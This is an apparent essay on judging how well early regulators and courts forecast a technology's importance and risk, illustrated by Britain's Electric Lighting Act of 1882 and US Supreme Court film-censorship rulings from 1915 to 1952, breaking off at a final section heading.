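# How well early regulators and courts forecast the importance of new technologies

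## What an early judgment forecasts and how to score it

Governments and courts regularly have to make decisions about new technologies. A legislature may license a technology, restrict it or leave it alone, and a court decides which existing law covers it. Nobody yet knows how many people will use the technology or what harm it will do, but the decision makes sense only under some assumptions about both. Years later, anyone can compare those assumptions with what happened.

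An early judgment is a law, regulation or court decision about a technology, made before anyone knows the technology's main uses and effects. Its implicit forecast is what someone would have to believe about the technology's future for the judgment to make sense, whether or not anyone stated it.

Sometimes officials state openly that they are forecasting. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut the video platform TikTok out of the United States unless its Chinese owner gave up control of the American operation. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to get such information. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction, because policymaking "often requires legislators to forecast future events". Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that judging what a foreign adversary may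 do takes "large elements of prophecy", quoting a 1948 opinion.

A formal decision to leave a technology alone is also an early judgment. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026) argues that a government that waits to regulate AI has made a decision, and that the waiting shapes what follows. The implicit forecast is that the harm will be small, or that there will be time to deal with it later.

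Implicit forecasts are often weaker than flat predictions. Congress only had to believe that China was likely enough to take TikTok's data to justify the cost of acting. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, anyone who puts the probability of the loss above C/L will find it worthwhile on average. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, a chance just over 1 in 20 is enough. About nineteen in twenty precautions taken at those odds will look unnecessary afterwards, even if all of them were sound. A single harm that never arrived is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast.

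### Importance and risk

Importance is how widely people end up using a technology and how much it changes economic or social life. Risk is how likely a technology is to do harm, and how much. The two forecasts draw on different evidence. Importance depends on prices, rival products and what people come to want, while risk often turns on chemistry or physics that researchers can study before mass use. A regulator can get one right and the other wrong, and can miss on each in either direction:

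- Importance too high: lawmakers plan, subsidise or write rules for a boom that never comes.
- Importance too low: rules for a novelty end up governing something that millions of people depend on.
- Risk too high: a false alarm, meaning a warning or restriction against a harm that turns out to be absent or much smaller than people feared.
- Risk too low: harm arrives that the rules did not provide for. If evidence pointed to the harm early and regulators did not act on it, this is a missed warning.

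The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies of hazards, calls false alarms "false positives" and missed warnings "false negatives". The agency's 2001 volume of the same title notes that nobody could have foreseen some of the costly consequences of inaction. An underestimate of risk therefore counts as a missed warning only if a warning existed at the time.

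A single judgment can overestimate one risk and underestimate another. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser say that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Each harm therefore needs its own score, because an overall rating of "too worried" or "too relaxed" about trains would miss one of these errors.

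Errors in forecasting a technology's importance also cause errors in forecasting its risks. Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI* (2023), recalls that a British Royal Commission studied the dangers of the motor car in 1906 and concluded that the chief one was the dust that cars threw up behind them. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. Much of that change comes from the growth in traffic. A regulator who judges the harm from each vehicle correctly, but expects a hundredth of the eventual traffic, will underestimate the total harm a hundredfold.

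### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the standard account of why these forecasts are hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, he reasoned, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must still be able to change the technology. Usually one of these conditions is missing. Early on, people know too little to justify control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

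The information half of the dilemma is that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee. The technology keeps changing, and, as Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, its effects show only after firms have deployed it at scale and people have adjusted their behaviour around it. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol.

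The power half concerns people's ability to change a technology. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Parson adds that by the time the harm is plain, the technology has gained political constituencies with an interest in keeping it as it is.

Many summaries of Collingridge stop at the dilemma and tend to leave out his remedy. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed his work and the later literature on responsible innovation, and found that the dilemma was cited far more than his arguments were engaged with in depth. Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he concentrated on the power half of the dilemma and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly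 and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense.

He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because little capital is lost if the decision proves wrong. He also thought a system of many small units was easier to change than one with a few very large units. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and looked for them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He was willing to give up economies of scale for flexibility.

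By the same reasoning, a rule that is hard to undo may be worth postponing if better information is coming.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring an air-pollution problem that nobody foresaw. Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Even if that is so, deciding whether the flexibility is worth its price requires a forecast of how frequent and severe mistakes are likely to be. The objection shows that easy correction cannot replace forecasting, but it hardly weakens Croy's milder final advice to keep some correctable options among those under development.

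If early prediction were impossible, every hit or miss would be luck, and scoring forecasts would be meaningless. Parson argues that experience refutes this extreme form of the dilemma. New machines often do harm through old mechanisms, such as combustion fumes or chemical waste, which researchers can study separately from the machine: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulators have had more trouble when the causal mechanism was newly identified, when the risk depended on how people and politics would respond, or when the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Croy similarly thinks anyone could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908.

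Foresight, then, comes in degrees, and a fair score has to allow for how much of it was available.

### Scoring a judgment in five steps

The method takes five steps, the same five for every technology.

1. What did the regulator or court decide? Record the date, the terms, whom the decision bound and for how long.
2. What did the decision assume about importance, and what about risk? Hearings, debates and written opinions sometimes give the answer outright. Otherwise, imagine that the officials had expected the opposite future and ask whether they would still have had reason to decide as they did. If so, the decision did not depend on that forecast.
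3. What could people have known at the time? List the evidence, the warnings and the rival predictions by date, and leave out everything that came later.
4. What happened? Compare actual use with the assumption about importance, and actual harm with the assumption about risk. Keep the two results apart.
5. How long did correction take, and what caused it? Correction time is the number of years between an early judgment and the decision that reversed or substantially revised it.

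Correction time is the method's closest measure of the power half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of controlling a technology once it is entrenched. If two regulators misjudge a technology equally badly, but one corrects the mistake in three years and the other in thirty, the consequences are very different. The reason for a correction matters as much as how long it took. A legislature may revise a rule because of new evidence, industry lobbying, or a newer technology that made the rule pointless, and only the first is learning. A long correction time is not always damning, since a small mistake may not have been worth the effort to fix.

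The European Environment Agency used a similar method for the 2001 volume of *Late lessons*. It asked specialists in hazards such as asbestos and radiation to date the early warnings, analyse how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs, benefits and lessons. The 2013 volume likewise uses seven structuring questions throughout. But a study of hazards cannot show how often officials misjudge a technology's importance, and any set of well-known cases overrepresents spectacular errors.

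### What can distort the score

A court should be scored only where its reasoning rests on a claim about what the technology is or will become, because a court answers a legal question and may have no view of the future. In the TikTok case, the justices asked whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, which is a much easier test to pass than whether Congress was right. They called their analysis narrow. They also repeated Justice Felix Frankfurter's warning from 1944, when the airplane and the radio were raising new legal problems, that courts should take care not to "embarrass the future". The forecast was Congress's, so Congress should get the score. When a ruling contains no forecast by the court, the fourth and fifth steps still apply, because the ruling had consequences and someone may have revised it.

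Scoring is harder when a rule changes the outcome by which people later judge it. After the reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011, Parson notes, public exposure to radiation was so low that the projected deaths from it round to zero. Exposure was low partly because the authorities had evacuated the neighbouring communities, which led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. The projection therefore cannot by itself show that the evacuation was an overreaction.

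Forecasts of importance may also be self-fulfilling. Collingridge described an example in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra supply to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast looks correct. The reverse can presumably happen when a legislature expects little of a technology, restricts it heavily and then observes that few people use it.

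Comparison helps with both problems. Another country or state may have had the same technology under a different rule, or the same place may have lifted its rule later. The difference in use or harm gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Such comparisons are imperfect, since countries differ in more than their laws. Where no comparison exists, the scorer should leave that part of the score open.

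Hindsight is the most familiar distortion. Once people know how a story ended, they notice the signs that pointed to the ending and overlook the rest, so an ordinary mistake looks like blindness. The environmental news service edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* that the European Environment Agency told its authors to judge each case by the "spirit of the times". The five steps apply the same discipline by putting the list of what people could have known, with a date for every item, ahead of the account of what happened.

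Besides dating a warning, a scorer has to decide how specific it must be before officials can be said to have missed it. The agency dated the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, yet the same preface described the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes, as having taken society by surprise. A warning that a dust is dangerous does not forecast a particular cancer decades later.

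Warnings that came to nothing are easy to forget. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) gives the example of "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-replicating robots consume all the matter on the planet. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the scenario and later conceded that it was not very likely. Officials making early judgments heard good and bad warnings together, so finding one person who turned out to be right is not enough. The better test is whether the evidence for that person's warning was visibly stronger, on the day of the decision, than the evidence for the others.

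## Electric lighting in Britain: the Act of 1882

Two kinds of electric light were on sale in Britain in 1882. Arc lamps, in which current crossed a gap between two carbon rods, were too harsh and noisy for ordinary rooms, so they lit streets, railway stations and foundries. Incandescent lamps, which Joseph Swan in Britain and Thomas Edison in the United States had developed separately in the late 1870s, suited houses and restaurants. Customers usually needed a generator on the premises, but Edison wanted to supply whole districts from one central station. In March 1882 he opened a showcase for the idea at Holborn Viaduct in London (Kennedy and Delargy, *The False Start*, 2025).

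A company could light a theatre or a factory without special powers, but to supply a district it had to dig up the streets, which required Parliament's permission. In 1879 a Commons committee had thought it too early for a general law. By the summer of 1882 members had introduced 30 or 31 electric lighting bills. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible as President of the Board of Trade, called his own general bill one of "exceptional urgency", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

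### The fear of another gas monopoly

Chamberlain told the Commons on 15 July that the bill was meant to put no obstacle in the way of electric light and to prevent a new monopoly like those of the gas, water and telegraph companies, which the public later had to buy out "at a ruinous price". As an example, a member for Leeds said that the town's corporation had paid £900,000 for the local gas companies when gas cost at least 4s. 6d. per thousand cubic feet, and had since cut the price to 1s. 10d. Ministers concluded that Parliament should fix the terms of purchase at the start, because companies would be harder to control once they were entrenched, which is the power half of the Collingridge dilemma.

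New York's experience suggests that the fear was reasonable. New York had left its gas companies largely unregulated. *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (Shiman, 1993) cites a state inquiry into their accounts for 1883, which found that the seven major companies in New York City spent about $1.18 to make a thousand cubic feet of gas and took in about $2.17.

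### Licences, orders and the right to buy

Under the Act, a company could get permission to use the streets in two ways, both through the Board of Trade. A licence was cheaper, but it lasted at most seven years, and the local authority had to consent to the grant and to any renewal. A provisional order could run much longer and did not need the local authority's consent, but Parliament had to confirm it, and the authority could oppose it there. Local authorities could also apply for powers to supply electricity themselves and raise the money on the rates, the local property tax. Chamberlain expected them to have preference over any company that applied at the same time.

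The controversial part was section 27, which let the local authority require the company to sell to it 21 years after Parliament confirmed an order, and every seven years after that. Opponents called the price a scrap-metal price. The authority would pay the market value of the land, buildings and equipment in their condition at the time, with nothing added for goodwill, being forced to sell, or past or future profits. *The State and Electrical Distribution* (Gordon, 1891) reprints the section at length.

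J. K. Cross, a member for Bolton, put the cost of lighting one square mile of a town at £200,000 or more, and feared that a company might get back only half its capital. On those figures, the company would have to recover £100,000 from its customers before the sale, on top of running costs and dividends. Leaving interest aside, that comes to about £14,300 a year over seven years, £4,800 over twenty-one and £2,400 over forty-two. A company with a shorter tenure therefore had to charge more, while competing with cheap gas. It also had little reason to buy better machinery in the last years of its tenure.

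William Fowler, MP for Cambridge, objected that the terms were "heads I win, tails you lose", because the local authority would take over a successful company and leave a failing one alone. Chamberlain replied that every company except Edison's had accepted them.

The bill originally set a tenure of seven years. A select committee raised it to fifteen, and the House of Lords to twenty-one. Chamberlain accepted the Lords' change on 14 August and explained why in a speech reported in Hansard. He said the committee had expected experiments with a street or a few houses, for which fifteen years would be enough. Within a few months it had come to seem "very probable that large installations would be made", some of them costing hundreds of thousands of pounds.

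### A second gas

The Act borrowed from gas law. Clause 8 of the bill incorporated sections 38 to 42, 45 and 46 of the Gasworks Clauses Act 1871 by number. Van der Werf (2003), in *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934*, a draft economic history, notes that the Act adopted portions of the gas laws of 1847 and 1871 by reference, substituting "electricity" for "gas" and "electric line" for "pipe". Parliament had designed the 1847 Act for reuse, and its section 5 explains how a later statute can incorporate parts of it (Irish Statute Book). Applicants also borrowed from gas law. The Incandescent Electric Lighting Company of Birmingham announced in The Gazette, the official journal, that it proposed to include provisions of both gas Acts in its order.

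The comparison with gas was a sound guide to street works, because cables and gas mains both run under roads in public use. Cables could also give a supplier a local monopoly, as gas pipes did.

Parliament had limited the dividends of gas companies, but for electricity it set no such limit and instead copied the purchase clause from the Tramways Act of 1870. Gordon, who worked in electricity supply and was writing for a volume against socialism, thought tramways a poor model. A tramway company had its street to itself and could fill its cars from the first day. An electricity company had to compete with gas and persuade nervous householders to pay for wiring, so its profits would come late, perhaps just as the local authority gained the right to buy. The tramway law also barred local authorities from running the cars for profit, so a company that was bought out could hope to lease the line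 back. The electricity law had no such bar. Gordon was a partisan, but these differences were real, and they all made the clause harsher for electricity than for trams.

The purchase clause, which provided for the buyout of a monopoly, makes sense only if Parliament thought electricity might become about as valuable as gas. Parliament also treated the local authority as the likely supplier and eventual owner, which suggests it believed each town would continue to generate its own electricity. If members had expected one power station to serve a region, they would have had little reason to divide the industry along council boundaries.

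Parliament knew that electricity could do more than give light. The bill's title in Hansard included "Lighting and other purposes". The parish authority of St Pancras in London gave notice in The Gazette that it wanted to supply electricity for "light, heat, and motive power". Werner Siemens had shown an electric tramline in Berlin in 1879. But the arguments over tenure and price were almost entirely about lamps. Parliament misjudged how far the other uses would spread and how large a network they would need.

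### What members could have known

In the Lords on 3 August, according to Hansard, Lord Salisbury warned that companies would carry all the risk while the public took the profits, and that consumers would suffer if the companies stayed away. Lord Cairns proposed passing the rest of the bill and postponing the purchase clause until the next session. The government answered that companies were eager to start. The Lord Chancellor said that one was ready to make 95 applications as soon as the bill passed.

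That evidence was weaker than it looked, because the applicants came forward during a stock-market mania. Fowler had told the Commons that shares in the Brush company on which investors had paid £4 were trading at £28, and that people were buying to resell. Members therefore knew about the prices when they voted. Enthusiasm at such prices is poor evidence that a business can survive for twenty-one years.

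Lord Sudeley, who moved the bill in the Lords, also promised that the terms "would hereafter have to be altered" if they failed to encourage supply. Salisbury doubted that Parliament would find it easy to change them. The Act contained no review date.

### Power, traction and the amendment of 1888

In the spring of 1888 the American engineer Frank Sprague opened a successful electric tramway in Richmond, Virginia, and other cities quickly followed. Factories adopted electric motors too. Kennedy and Delargy write that within a decade of the Siemens brothers' early experiments, power was the fastest-growing use of electricity and the main source of rising productivity in manufacturing. A station that sold only evening light left costly machines idle for most of the day. Trams and motors spread the cost over more hours, which made current cheaper. Lower prices attracted more customers, and larger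 generators then became worth building. Engineers also learned to send alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, over long distances at high voltage.

Council boundaries suited this technology poorly. Van der Werf describes many small monopolies in Britain, each generating its own supply, with different voltages, frequencies and kinds of current. In the Act, Parliament underestimated both the range of uses for electricity and the reach of the network. Its forecast of risk is harder to judge, because the Act itself kept large private monopolies from forming. The maximum prices that Parliament wrote into each order mattered little. Of 296 suppliers with figures for 1919, van der Werf finds only two whose average revenue was above eight pence a unit, the most common maximum.

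Parliament took six years to correct the Act, prompted by evidence of its failure and pressure from the industry. Chamberlain received a delegation of electrical companies in November 1884, when nobody was yet supplying electricity under the Act, and set new legislation in motion. Three rival bills reached the Lords in 1886, and Parliament passed an amending Act in August 1888. It doubled the companies' tenure to forty-two years and gave local authorities further chances to buy them out every ten years after that.

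Historians disagree about what else changed. Van der Werf, like Kennedy and Delargy, writes that after 1888 a council had to pay for a company as a going concern, meaning a working business with its profits. Gordon, who quotes the new wording, says the price was still the value of the equipment, with some regard to its being ready for immediate use. His account is safer because it follows the text. The Act also let the two sides agree on other terms, and some companies got a going-concern price, which may explain the confusion.

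Parliament, however, strengthened local control in 1888. Under the 1882 Act a company could seek a provisional order without the council's consent, but from 1888 it needed that consent unless the Board of Trade waived it. Companies and councils made more than a hundred applications in the last session before Gordon wrote, and he found no order that the Board had granted without the local body's written agreement. In Barrow-in-Furness the corporation, which owned the gasworks, objected that nobody wanted electric light. The applicant had canvassed the town and found enough customers, but the Board refused the order.

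Parliament therefore corrected its forecast of how long investors needed but kept its assumption that supply was local. A 1919 bill sought to reorganise generation into larger districts, but the Lords removed its compulsory powers. Effective reform came only in 1926, forty-four years after the original Act, and led to a national grid.

### Did the Act cripple the industry?

By 1890 Britain was far behind the United States in electric lighting. Shiman counts almost 2,000 American central stations in 1891, compared with about 25 British ones in 1889. Many contemporaries and later historians blamed the Act. Gordon's best evidence is that the Board of Trade granted companies fifty-five provisional orders in 1883, but by 1886 only one was still in force, and no work had been done under it. Engineers told a parliamentary committee that towns in America and on the Continent routinely had central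 stations, and that no legislature there had tried to take over the business.

But the orders lapsed just after a financial crash, so either the Act or the crash could have been the cause. In *Shorting the Future?*, Kennedy and Delargy (2020) used share prices to try to separate the two effects. They compared the prices of partly paid electrical shares that the public had bought for cash with those of shares in other companies, chosen by market value from the 1,197 quoted in a monthly investors' manual. If investors thought that the Act or competition from gas would ruin the industry, the electrical shares should have fallen as the bad news arrived. They found that the Act and gas competition both had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's market launch in 1882, and blamed the managers of its leading company instead.

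The order of events supports the view that the limit on companies' tenure did not cause the fall in electric lighting shares. The select committee settled on a fifteen-year tenure in late May. Shares in Hammond, a company that sold the Brush system, peaked at £12 in June. Parliament extended the tenure to twenty-one years in August, yet the shares had fallen to £3 by the end of December. But evidence from 1882 cannot show how many stations investors would have funded over the next five years under a more generous law.

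*The False Start*, by Kennedy and Delargy, records every sum that electrical companies raised on British stock exchanges from 1880 to 1888, and what shareholders got back. In 1882 thirty-nine ventures raised £2.2 million in cash. By comparison, Edison raised about £370,000 in all before 1886. Nearly half of the British money went to Anglo-American Brush, which owned the rights to an American arc-lighting system, and to sixteen companies that had bought local rights from it.

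Brush wasted its share. In August 1882 its directors paid out the cash from those sales as a special dividend of 100 per cent, with a bonus for themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. Brush's share price collapsed, and by the end of 1885 all but one of the local companies had gone into liquidation, returning less than a tenth of what their shareholders had paid in. Customers became wary, and banks would not lend.

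Kennedy and Delargy nevertheless conclude that the Act "undeniably inhibited British electrification", and their figures for companies launched after 1882 help to show how.

| Year | Raised by supply companies | Raised by equipment makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | £50,000 | £34,000 |
| 1884 | £1,000 | £45,000 |
| 1885 | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| 1886 | £60,000 | £6,000 |
| 1887 | £561,000 | £28,000 |
| 1888 | £434,000 | £311,000 |

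The purchase clause applied to companies that supplied electricity, but not to those that made lamps and generators. In 1887, when investors expected Parliament to relax the Act, investment in supply companies rose more than ninefold, while investment in equipment makers stayed small. A general recovery of confidence should have raised both. The comparison is imperfect because the Brush affair had hurt the reputation of equipment makers in particular, but it is the strongest sign in these figures that the Act had been holding back investment.

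Some companies avoided the Act's controls, which depended on use of the streets, by stringing their wires over roofs. Robert Hammond's installations led to small public supplies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton. In Liverpool two engineers started a company in January 1883 with a nominal capital of £10,000 and ran cables over the rooftops to hotels and theatres. Liverpool Corporation bought the company in 1896 for £405,000, which gave shareholders a return of 9.3 per cent a year.

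Kennedy and Delargy go further and call the early fears of compulsory purchase badly misguided. Local authorities bought seventeen private companies before the First World War, only one of them by compulsion, and investors earned an average of 11.1 per cent a year, weighted by the amount invested. This part of their case is weaker because at least twelve of the seventeen companies began in 1889 or later, under the longer tenure. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what investors in 1883 should have expected from the original terms. Rooftop wires also suited a compact city centre better than a whole town.

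Cheap gas is the main rival explanation. In the early 1880s gas cost 79 cents per thousand cubic feet in London and $2.25 in New York, so electric light faced much stiffer competition in Britain. Shiman tested this explanation for arc lighting and found that it accounts for only part of the gap. Coal and labour were also cheaper in Britain, and he estimates that electricity should have cost 10 to 40 per cent less there than in America. Most American cities that adopted arc lamps paid 5 to 40 per cent more than gas cost because the light was brighter, and New York eventually paid about three times as much. British authorities ran trials in 1882, found electricity more expensive (in Chelsea the electric bid was double the gas bill) and mostly went back to gas.

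Those trials took place too early for the Act to have caused their result, so it was not responsible for all of the weak demand. Shiman lists the Act and the hostility of local authorities as further causes, but he did not examine them in that paper, and his comparison provides less evidence about incandescent light in private houses.

The Brush directors did most of the damage to the electric lighting industry in 1882, and cheap gas limited what even a sound company could sell. The Act did not wreck a healthy industry that year, but its purchase clause discouraged investment in large central stations from 1883 to 1887. Nobody can say by how much, because investors had another good reason to stay away at the same time.

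The case against local control is stronger and covers a longer period. Kennedy and Delargy regard local control as the fundamental obstacle, more important than the twenty-one-year term. Municipal works supplied about a third of the gas sold in Britain, so many of the councils that decided on electricity owned its competitor. Even councils that favoured electricity could plan only for their own districts. Newcastle was the one region to escape local control, because a group of firms there had close family ties, influence in local government and a common interest in cheap power for industry. Its engineers built an alternating-current system that served factories as well as lamps. Newcastle also had heavy industry and exceptionally able engineers, so freedom from municipal boundaries explains only part of its success.

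## Motion pictures in the US Supreme Court: 1915 to 1952

American judges based their rules for film on those for the theatre, which cities had long controlled by licence, much as Parliament had based its rules for electricity on those for gas and tramways. In a ruling that stood for 37 years, the U.S. Supreme Court held in February 1915 that a state could require censors to approve a film before the public saw it. The Court reasoned that showing films was a business like the theatre or the circus and not part of the press.

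### Ohio's board of censors

According to Hwang's *From Spectacle to Speech* (2014), the first American theatres built only for films opened in 1902, and within a decade the country had more than 20,000. Reformers worried about what children saw in them. In 1907 Chicago authorized its police chief to refuse permits for obscene or immoral films, and Pennsylvania set up a state board of censors in 1911.

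Ohio passed its own law on 16 April 1913. A board of censors had to view every film before the distributor delivered it to a theatre, and could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". Each showing of an unapproved film carried a penalty. A company could ask the state courts to review the board's decision.

The Mutual Film Corporation, one of the country's leading distributors, challenged the law. Its business depended on releasing a film in every theatre on the same day, and Hwang writes that it worked with seven or eight thousand theatres. Ohio charged a dollar for each reel of up to 1,000 feet, including copies. A reel was worth about $100, so the fee was about 1 per cent of its value. Delay was a bigger problem. McKenna's statement of the case records that Mutual had at least 2,500 reels in Detroit that it could not show in Ohio until the board had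 watched them. Other states and cities had their own censors, and Mutual's president, Harry Aitken, complained that "what pleases one censor displeases another".

Mutual argued that the law burdened trade between states, that it gave the censors legislative power without any standard to guide them, and that it violated freedom of speech. A federal district court refused to block the law. Koppes notes in *Show Stoppers* (2012) that Mutual devoted 51 of the 63 pages of its brief on appeal to free speech.

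### "A business pure and simple"

Justice Joseph McKenna wrote the unanimous opinion in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). He quickly rejected the interstate commerce claim because Ohio's censorship law covered only films to be shown in the state. Mutual had also warned that words as vague as "moral" and "harmless" would let a censor discriminate against a propaganda film. McKenna answered that such words "get precision from the sense and experience of men".

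Mutual's free-speech argument relied on Ohio's constitution, which said that every citizen could "freely speak, write, and publish" and would be responsible for abusing that right. It also forbade any law restraining speech or the press. Mutual argued that Ohio could therefore punish someone for showing a harmful film but could not inspect films beforehand. Its lawyers described films as a means of teaching science and history and of political campaigning.

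McKenna did not dispute that description. Films might be "mediums of thought, but so are many things", he wrote, naming the theatre and the circus. He argued that if carrying ideas were enough to earn freedom of the press, every show advertised on a billboard would have it. Yet cities had licensed theatres for decades, and courts had upheld those licences without anyone suggesting that they repressed opinion. He concluded that exhibiting films was "a business pure and simple, originated and conducted for profit", and that Ohio's constitution did not treat it as part of the press or as one of the "organs of public opinion".

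He then argued that film needed more supervision because it drew men, women and children into one audience, which made it "more insidious in corruption". He wrote that films were "capable of evil, having power for it, the greater because of their attractiveness".

The Court recognised that film was popular and could influence people. It also allowed that the influence might grow, since it found no fault with the law "however missionary of opinion films are or may become". But it misjudged the kind of importance film would have, treating it as an amusement with moral effects rather than a way for the public to get news and argue about politics. This view fits badly with the rest of the opinion, because a medium powerful enough to corrupt its audience could presumably also influence its opinions.

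### What the justices could have known

Estimates of the daily film audience varied widely. The Reverend H. N. Pringle, who wanted federal censorship, told a House committee in 1914 that at least 18,000 picture shows drew about ten million people a day, according to the hearing record, *Motion Picture Commission*. In *The photoplay* (1916), the Harvard psychologist Hugo Münsterberg wrote that enthusiasts also put the figure at ten million, while sceptics put it at two or three million. An undated newspaper report, *Millions See Moving Pictures*, quotes a speaker who put daily attendance at more than four million, four times that of all other theatres combined. The United States had about 100 million people, so even by the sceptics' estimate, 2 or 3 per cent of the population went to the pictures each day.

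The justices also had evidence that film carried news. Mutual's complaint described the "Mutual Weekly", a newsreel that showed the events newspapers were covering, with pictures obtained a few days after they happened. McKenna summarised this in his statement of the case but did not return to it in his reasoning, unless he meant to include it when he called films "mere representations of events, of ideas and sentiments published and known". Before the First World War, a worldwide system was already distributing newsreels twice a week, according to *The Forgotten Role of the Global Newsreel Industry in the Long Transition*.

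Filmmakers had also begun to take sides in politics. VoegelinView's *Beyond Free Speech and Propaganda* describes theatre owners of the 1910s who saw the cinema as a democratic forum, and films that attacked saloons, which competed with theatres for customers. The most famous political film of the decade, D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation*, glorified the Ku Klux Klan and met protests and bans in many cities. *Watching the Screen*, a history of how the press and the censors treated early film, wrongly says that the Mutual case was about Griffith's film. Most of the protests and bans came after the ruling, so the justices cannot be blamed for ignoring them.

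In 1915, however, most films were short, silent entertainments, and Hwang describes their audience as mainly low-paid workers and children. The Court's view was also widely held. A week before the ruling, the House Committee on Education voted unanimously for a federal censorship bill, although opponents had told Congress that it would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and a free press. The justices could have seen that film was becoming a news medium, but few people in authority thought this should protect it from censors.

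### Boards, newsreels and the Production Code

Only three more states set up boards after the ruling: Maryland in 1916, New York in 1921 and Virginia in 1922. Macmillan's *Citizens and Lawmakers Control the Movies*, a textbook extract, says that more than ninety cities had boards by 1920. It also counts twenty-two state boards by 1923, but *Watching the Screen* lists only six, with dates, and is probably right. These six boards also affected other states, because local authorities often accepted a neighbouring state's cuts. West Virginia, for example, tended to get films in the versions Pennsylvania had edited.

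*Watching the Screen* reproduces a count of the cuts that censorship boards ordered in 1928. The boards passed only 42 of 572 films untouched and demanded 2,960 cuts, just over half of them for dangerous weapons, suggestive sex or crime. Most of the cuts were the kind of moral supervision that the Court had in mind. But the boards also removed political material, and two critics who studied them in 1930 reported that New York's board would not allow ugly remarks about politicians.

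Meanwhile the federal government used film as an organ of public opinion. In 1917, two years after the ruling, President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information, which distributed films to win support for the war. Franklin Roosevelt set up a similar bureau in 1942. By the 1930s theatres routinely showed eight-minute newsreels, released twice a week. According to estimates Koppes gives, weekly attendance reached about 80 million in 1930 and as many as 90 million during the Second World War. In 1941 the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee wrote that suppressing newsreels would be "much the same as suppressing newspapers".

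The studios responded to the boards by censoring themselves. In 1922 they formed a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general. It issued voluntary guidelines, which producers mostly ignored. Sound made local censorship a more urgent problem, because cutting dialogue could make a scene unintelligible. The association adopted a detailed Production Code in 1930, and from 1934 it reviewed scripts and finished films and could fine a member $25,000 for releasing a film without its approval.

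Hays insisted that films were harmless, apolitical entertainment. VoegelinView argues that the big producers removed politics from the screen in the 1920s because controversy invited regulation and free speech would have helped their independent rivals. To that extent, the industry made the Court's description of film accurate. Wartime suspicion of propaganda and the disputes over Griffith's film also pushed producers away from politics, so the ruling was only one cause. European experience suggests that censorship alone does not keep politics off the screen. Koppes notes that every European country censored films, often more strictly than the United States, yet Soviet and Nazi film-makers produced some of the most overtly political films of the period with their governments' approval.

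### The reversal in *Burstyn v. Wilson*

In 1950 Joseph Burstyn, an independent distributor, brought *The Miracle* to New York. The forty-minute Italian film is about a young woman who believes that St Joseph is the father of her child. The state licensed the film that November, but after protests the state's education authorities declared it "sacrilegious" and withdrew the licence in February 1951. Burstyn took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously for him on 26 May 1952.

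Digital History's *The Miracle Decision* (1952) reprints the main passages of Justice Tom Clark's opinion. Clark called films "a significant medium for the communication of ideas" and said that designing them to entertain did not make them a less important organ of public opinion. He quoted a 1948 case in which the Court had found the line between informing and entertaining too elusive to determine what freedom of the press covers. He answered the argument about profit by noting that publishers also sell books and newspapers for profit. He added that a greater capacity for evil, if films had one, might affect how far a community could control them but would not justify almost unlimited censorship.

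Clark's reply about profit needed no new evidence, because newspapers were already businesses in 1915. His claim about ideas was easier to make after decades of newsreels, sound and wartime propaganda. He left open whether films were dangerous. The Payne Fund, a private foundation, had spent more than $200,000 on studies of how films affected children. Koppes calls the results nuanced and somewhat ambiguous, so nobody can say with confidence whether the Court of 1915 overestimated the risk.

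Clark decided only that a state could not ban a film as sacrilegious, so the boards kept operating. In 1953 New York's highest court upheld a ban on the French film *La Ronde* for immorality, as Geltzer recounts in *Forbidden Films and the First Amendment*. The Supreme Court overturned that ban and one from Ohio in January 1954. Ohio's supreme court struck down the state's 1913 law by the end of that year, but Maryland's board operated until 1981.

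### Why correction took 37 years

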